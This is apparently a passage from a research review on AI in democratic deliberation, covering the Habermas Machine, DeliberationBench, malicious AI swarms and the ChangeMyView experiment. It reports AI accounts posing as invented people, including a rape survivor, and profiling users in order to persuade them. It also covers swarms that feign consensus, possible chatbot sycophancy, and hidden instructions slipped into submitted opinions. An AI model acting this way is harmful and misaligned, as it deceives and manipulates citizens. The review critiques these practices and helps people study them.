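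Labels can have a similar effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that an AI label made policy articles seem less accurate but had little effect beyond that. But Gallegos and colleagues found no significant change in perceived accuracy when they labelled persuasive policy messages. Perhaps readers expect someone to have checked an article but not an argument.

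A single false denial doesn't seem to lower trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found no clear change compared with silence, but only 23% to 33% of people in the comparison groups trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim of misinformation than after an apology, possibly because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. In Grohmann and colleagues' experiment, people who were more suspicious of the video also trusted the media less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust of the media may have come first.

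Schiff and colleagues also cropped the news banners from their clips, so their results can't show whether a denial would do less to discredit a video from a familiar outlet than one from an unknown outlet. Simon and Altay argue that people judge a video largely by who shared it, which suggests that it would. If so, politicians could more easily discredit a video from a resident with a phone or a new local website than one from a national broadcaster. In a small town, such residents and websites may be the only ones watching the council.

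There is less evidence about trust in politicians' own statements. Participants gave politicians some credit for false denials, even across party lines, so they were still paying attention to what politicians said. But doubt about recordings can also hurt honest officials. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off a failed coup.

### Weighing denial against scrutiny

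Researchers have used surveys to measure how a false denial affects a politician's support, but the evidence that real politicians escape punishment by blaming AI is anecdotal. Researchers have also measured how accurately an LLM can match comments to rules. DOCKET wasn't built to test whether tools like this lead to more officials losing their jobs.

A rough calculation shows how much extra scrutiny would make up for the denials. Suppose a newspaper exposes 10 scandals a year and 44% of its readers believe each story. If every politician then claims the story is fake and belief falls to 36%, as in Schiff and colleagues' last experiment, the paper would have to expose about 12 scandals a year to produce the same number of correct beliefs. That increase of about 22% seems achievable for a newsroom newly able to search every contract and donation. The calculation may overstate AI's effect,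 since a plain denial might have lowered belief nearly as much. But it also assumes that the extra stories are as serious as the old ones and that readers don't tire of them.

A field experiment could replace these guesses with evidence. Researchers could recruit 200 local newspapers and randomly give half of them an LLM tool for searching council minutes, contracts and donations. After a year, they would count how many findings survived a human check and how many led to a resignation, a repayment or a change of policy. They could also show samples of residents a story about an official, varying whether it included the official's real response and whether it appeared under the name of a familiar paper or an unknown website. They would then ask what the residents thought the official had done. If residents of towns where the paper had the tool knew more about their councils than residents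 of other towns, even after reading the denials, AI would be helping the public more than it helped officials who lie.

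## Experiments in group discussion

Citizens who know what an official has done still have to work out together what they want done about it. In most of the experiments so far, one person read a message or talked with a chatbot. In a group, an LLM can also draft a statement that everyone can accept, reword an insult before anyone reads it, or pretend to be several members of the group.

### The Habermas Machine

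Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They called the system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas's idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. A round takes about 15 minutes:

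1. Each person in a group of about five privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the system uses the predictions to hold a simulated election.
4. The people rank the leading drafts themselves, and each person privately criticises the winner.
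5. The LLM uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and the group ranks the best of those.

The Habermas Machine counts full rankings of the drafts under a rule that stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three people in a group of five want to lower the voting age, and the LLM drafts three similar statements for their side and one for the other. If each person voted only for their favourite draft, the three supporters might each choose a different one, and the opponents' statement would win with two votes.

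Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. The mediators got some training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, and people tended to like longer statements, but they still agreed with the machine's more after the researchers controlled for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

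The machine's lead over amateur mediators is modest, and a professional mediator might have done better. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on speed, since the machine took seconds and the human mediators took minutes.

The researchers also measured whether groups ended up less divided, using the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a policy and the share that disagreed. An 80–20 split scores 60 and an even split scores 0. Across three sets of groups with 1,692 people in total, the score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person doing so in every fifth group.

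Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and the members of each group came no closer to agreement. Tessler and colleagues recruited these people separately, so this comparison is weaker than one with random assignment. Groups also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so mediation may bring people together whether or not an AI does it.

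### A small citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine in three weekly sessions. They discussed nine questions, and opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five:

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
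| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and views on Brexit didn't change. These are before-and-after changes with no comparison group, and participants heard no expert testimony, which a full citizens' assembly normally includes.

Several of the shifts are towards positions common on the left, so they might reflect the slant that audits have found in LLMs. Tessler and colleagues found no clear relationship between how far the machine's statements leaned towards a position and how far groups moved towards it. However, the estimate was positive and came from only about 125 group discussions, so the test could have missed a small effect.

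The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model now long out of date. It still did better than the newer and larger Gemini 1.5 Pro given ordinary instructions, probably because the researchers had trained it on people's ratings of group statements. Training a current model the same way should give better results. Later projects have mostly changed what the AI does, for example by having it run a live discussion or stand in for the participants.

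### Rewording an argument before sending it

A mediator can also help people who are talking directly to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat online. By design, one partner in half of the pairs had a GPT-3 assistant. At every other turn, the assistant suggested three rewordings of the message that person was about to send. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged that the other view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The sender could pick a version, edit it or keep the original.

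Senders accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions. When the assistant had intervened at least once, the sender's partner rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher and scored 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, a willingness to let political opponents make their case and to listen to it. After four interventions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about guns.

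The gains had disappeared by a follow-up nearly three months later. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran the planned length, which suggests that many people won't stay in an argument with a stranger even after volunteering for it. It is also debatable whether someone has been heard when a model wrote the sentence that made them feel heard. But the sender chose to send it, and a person who borrows a polite phrase from a friend still means it.

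This assistant has no position of its own to argue for, unlike a persuasive chatbot. An ordinary chatbot that discusses politics falls somewhere in between, because it may change the user's views without being asked to.

### Whether a chatbot moves people as discussion does

It is hard to judge whether such changes are good without first agreeing on the right answer about, say, taxes. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) try to avoid this problem by using deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the same questions again.

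Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four such polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three-quarters of them to discuss one set of proposals with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. The other participants chatted with an LLM about travel.

After chats that averaged 10 minutes, 44% of people in the discussion group said their views had changed. Proposals that had gained more support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain more after the chats. Chance alone would produce an association this strong only one or two times in a hundred. This pattern didn't appear after the travel chats, so answering the questions twice can't explain it. The six models had very similar effects.

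The correlation is measured across proposals, so it can be high even when the changes on individual proposals are wrong. Suppose deliberation raised support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, while a chatbot lowered it by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 points. The correlation would be perfect, although the chatbot moved people in the opposite direction on every proposal. Hewitt and colleagues sensibly recommend examining each large mismatch individually.

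Deliberation in the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by an average of 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, but the chatbots left it about the same. People's answers also became slightly more spread out after the chats, though the difference from the travel group could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, since a chatbot may agree with a user where a neighbour with different politics would object, but they didn't test this explanation.

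The main objection to DeliberationBench is that it builds one ideal of politics into the measure. Someone has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues accept that no choice is free of bias. They also acknowledge that the method comes from Western liberal democracy and that other traditions may define good influence differently. A trade unionist who thinks workers win fair treatment by bargaining hard might not accept that a calm discussion among strangers shows what people ought to think. A chatbot could also score lower for correcting a mistake that everyone in the original poll had made.

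The researchers' defence is that people who disagree about taxes can still agree on a fair way to change one's mind. This is persuasive for complicated policies that most people haven't studied, but less so for the half of the test's topics that are about how chatbots should behave. The polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the facts had changed too much.

### Agreement that hides a minority

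The other objections are to AI mediation itself. A group statement can win support by being vague, and Lazar and Manuali point out that approval alone can't show whether a statement resolves a disagreement or obscures it. Most groups would probably accept "we should protect the countryside while keeping energy affordable", but a council couldn't use that to decide whether to allow a wind farm.

Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine gave minorities at least their fair share of influence. They converted each opinion and statement into numbers and measured where it fell between agreeing and disagreeing with the policy. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the revised one, written after people had criticised the first.

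This is good evidence that the machine didn't simply side with the majority. But a bland statement would also fall somewhere between the two sides, so the measure can't show whether the machine kept the minority's reasons. People's own views also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that the philosopher Habermas never wanted discussion to be steered towards consensus, and that a machine built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason with each other. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record several views, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair.

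In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues had groups of four master's students discuss two Dutch climate policies with an AI. In one session, the AI summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. In the other, it raised arguments that nobody had made, based on a survey of more than 12,000 Dutch people. When the AI raised these arguments, fewer students shifted further towards the side their group already favoured. The experiment had only 16 students and is little more than a pilot, but it suggests that an AI that introduces absent opinions could be useful in a town meeting where the same few people always turn up.

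### Statements nobody can check

People who lose a vote can see how it was counted, which gives them a reason to accept the result. Lazar and Manuali argue that people who dislike an LLM's statement lack this reason, because nobody can inspect how the model produced it and a second run might produce something else. If the decision mattered, people would also have an incentive to manipulate the model, for example by submitting an "opinion" that contained hidden instructions.

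The Habermas Machine partly answers this objection, because people rank the final drafts themselves and the rule for counting their rankings is public. But an LLM still writes all the drafts, and the system uses predicted votes to choose which ones people see.

Five people can check the AI's statement against what they wrote, but a thousand opinions are too many for anyone to compare. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler and others, 2026) proposes dividing a thousand people into 100 virtual tables of ten, with the AI finding common ground at each table. The AI would then combine the tables' statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into one. Anyone could check their own table's statement and follow it through the later rounds.

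This would make the process easier to inspect, but it could exclude minority views. If a tenth of the thousand people oppose a plan and are spread evenly, each table has one opponent. Leaving out that person's objections may seem a small loss at any one table, but if every table does it, the objections of 100 people disappear before the second stage.

### Who owns the mediator

A company that runs an AI mediator could influence many groups at once, and participants would have trouble noticing, just as users do with a slanted assistant. Technology companies have also paid for much of the research. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and they encourage other forms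 of participation that might come from outside the industry.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also reports a broader criticism by Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who argue that treating democracy's problems as technical ones takes the politics out of them and bypasses the organisations that normally mediate between citizens and the state. For instance, a council that can ask an AI what residents think may see less need to meet the tenants' association.

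Part of this problem has a practical solution. Xia and colleagues used an open model, DeepSeek-V4, partly because an organiser can run it locally, so no company can change it mid-project. The DeepMind researchers published their questions and data so others can check their analysis. These steps leave open who should choose the question a group discusses, and that choice may matter more than the model.

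### People who never answer each other

In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants wrote to the machine and never to one another, so nobody could dominate the conversation and shy people could say what they thought. Tessler and colleagues accept that this format also removes body language and the chance to form relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, a response published in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation.

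Lazar and Manuali suspect that much of the benefit of deliberation comes from meeting in person, because people are more willing to make concessions to someone they can see. They also think a lack of mediators isn't the main obstacle, since most voters don't want to spend their evenings deliberating.

*Habermolt* (2026) delegates deliberation to AI representatives. AI has already made mediation faster, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Delegation would save them a lot of time, but an argument that might have changed someone's mind can't have the same effect on a representative that works from what that person said last week. Lazar and Manuali also argue that people can't develop the habits of a good citizen by handing politics over to software.

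An AI can also save organisers work without replacing the conversation. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries that used a platform from Stanford University. Groups of eight to ten people talked by video while the software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and stepped in when someone was rude. Participants still questioned human experts, and the whole process took about ten hours. An AI used in this way has far less opportunity to misrepresent what people say.

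### Keeping LLMs out of formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali would keep LLMs out of formal decisions because the losing side is bound by the result. They argue that the losers can accept a procedure only if it is simple, secure, fair, transparent and open to challenge. Unlike an LLM, a majority vote that respects basic rights meets this standard.

They also doubt that we can learn much about real politics from the experiments. Like jurors, participants have little at stake and no party telling them what to think. Almost any method of deliberation would look good under those conditions. A homeowner whose street is about to get a tram line may be much less willing to endorse a friendly group statement.

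Mistakes do less damage in informal public debate because the result doesn't bind anyone. Lazar and Manuali suggest using LLMs there to reorder social media feeds, moderate content, translate, and explain policy to people who struggle with official language. They would also accept some AI-supported forums where citizens find out what others think, as long as the forums don't make decisions.

They concede that there is no clear line between formal and informal debate. A council might ask an AI mediator for advice, then adopt its statement and present it as the public's decision. The best safeguard is probably to publish the original opinions alongside the statement and have elected members vote on it openly, so that residents can hold them accountable. The council could then benefit from the AI's speed while its members still made the final decision.

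### Accounts that pretend to agree

All these uses depend on the participants being real. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* about groups of AI-run accounts that pose as people in public discussions. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can operate on several platforms.

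The paper, published in *Science*, is a policy argument and reports no experiment. Its central claim is that a swarm can change minds by feigning consensus, because people are often influenced by what others seem to think. Suppose 40 residents discuss a new road online and 10 of them support it. If someone adds 21 fake supporters, 31 of the 61 accounts favour the road, so it appears to have majority support even if the fake accounts offer no good arguments.

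Fake agreement also misleads people who reason carefully. Suppose a resident is 1.5 times as likely to post a comment supporting the road if it is needed as if it isn't. Ten independent comments should then multiply the odds that it is needed by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If one person runs all ten accounts, the comments should count as one at most, and as nothing if that person would have praised the road whether or not it was needed. A reader who doesn't know that one person wrote them all will be far too confident that the road is needed.

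Schroeder and colleagues describe other possible harms, including coordinated abuse that drives people out of public life and swarms that could fill the web with text that later models learn from. They say these harms may occur under some conditions, and that people might respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on professional journalism.

Earlier campaigns give some reason for doubt. When Russia ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. In October 2026, however, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* still described the full capabilities of swarms as emerging, not entrenched.

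### The ChangeMyView experiment

The best-known trial of undisclosed AI accounts in a real discussion took place on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 LLM-written comments on the forum without telling its users or moderators.

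Some of the comments were false testimony written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some replies, another LLM first guessed the original poster's age, gender and politics.

The researchers' draft paper reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The comparison favored the AI accounts, which wrote a full argument each time, while many people on the forum post only a quick remark. Users there have also asked for opposing arguments, so they may be easier to persuade than people elsewhere. The AI accounts didn't pose as a crowd, so the experiment provides little evidence about feigned consensus.

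It is more informative about detection. According to the draft, no user raised concerns that an AI had written the comments, but Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts. A platform can see details readers can't, such as how and when someone created an account.

The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers replied that telling people would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know what malicious users could do. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

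The moderators had the stronger case. Researchers could have invited volunteers to a private forum, told them that some accounts might be AI, and explained everything afterwards. The warning would have made volunteers more suspicious than ordinary users, and the results less realistic. But the researchers could still have varied the number of fake supporters and measured how many it took to change people's minds, which the secret experiment didn't do.

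### Finding a swarm

Platforms, like government agencies, can no longer rely on copied wording to detect coordinated accounts, and an LLM can also have each account post on its own schedule. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want platforms to monitor continuously for less obvious signs of coordination, such as a cluster of accounts whose arguments all shift in the same direction, and to let outsiders audit the results. Platforms would then not have to decide which opinions are true.

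Coordinated fake accounts are hard to detect because real people coordinate too. If a hospital announces that it will close its maternity ward, hundreds of residents may join a discussion on the same evening and make the same three points. A swarm of fake accounts can learn to imitate this pattern, and a strict detector might then remove the residents. Platforms may also lack a reason to search thoroughly, because fake accounts make their sites seem busier.

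Schroeder and colleagues also suggest labelling posts that probably come from a swarm and letting users hide them. A mistaken label does less damage than a mistaken ban, but labels still give people an easy way to dismiss an opponent as a bot. Someone who wants to spoil a discussion may not mind being caught, since news of fake accounts makes everyone else's comments look suspect. A local forum could avoid some of these problems by checking once that each member is a real resident, then letting them post under any name.
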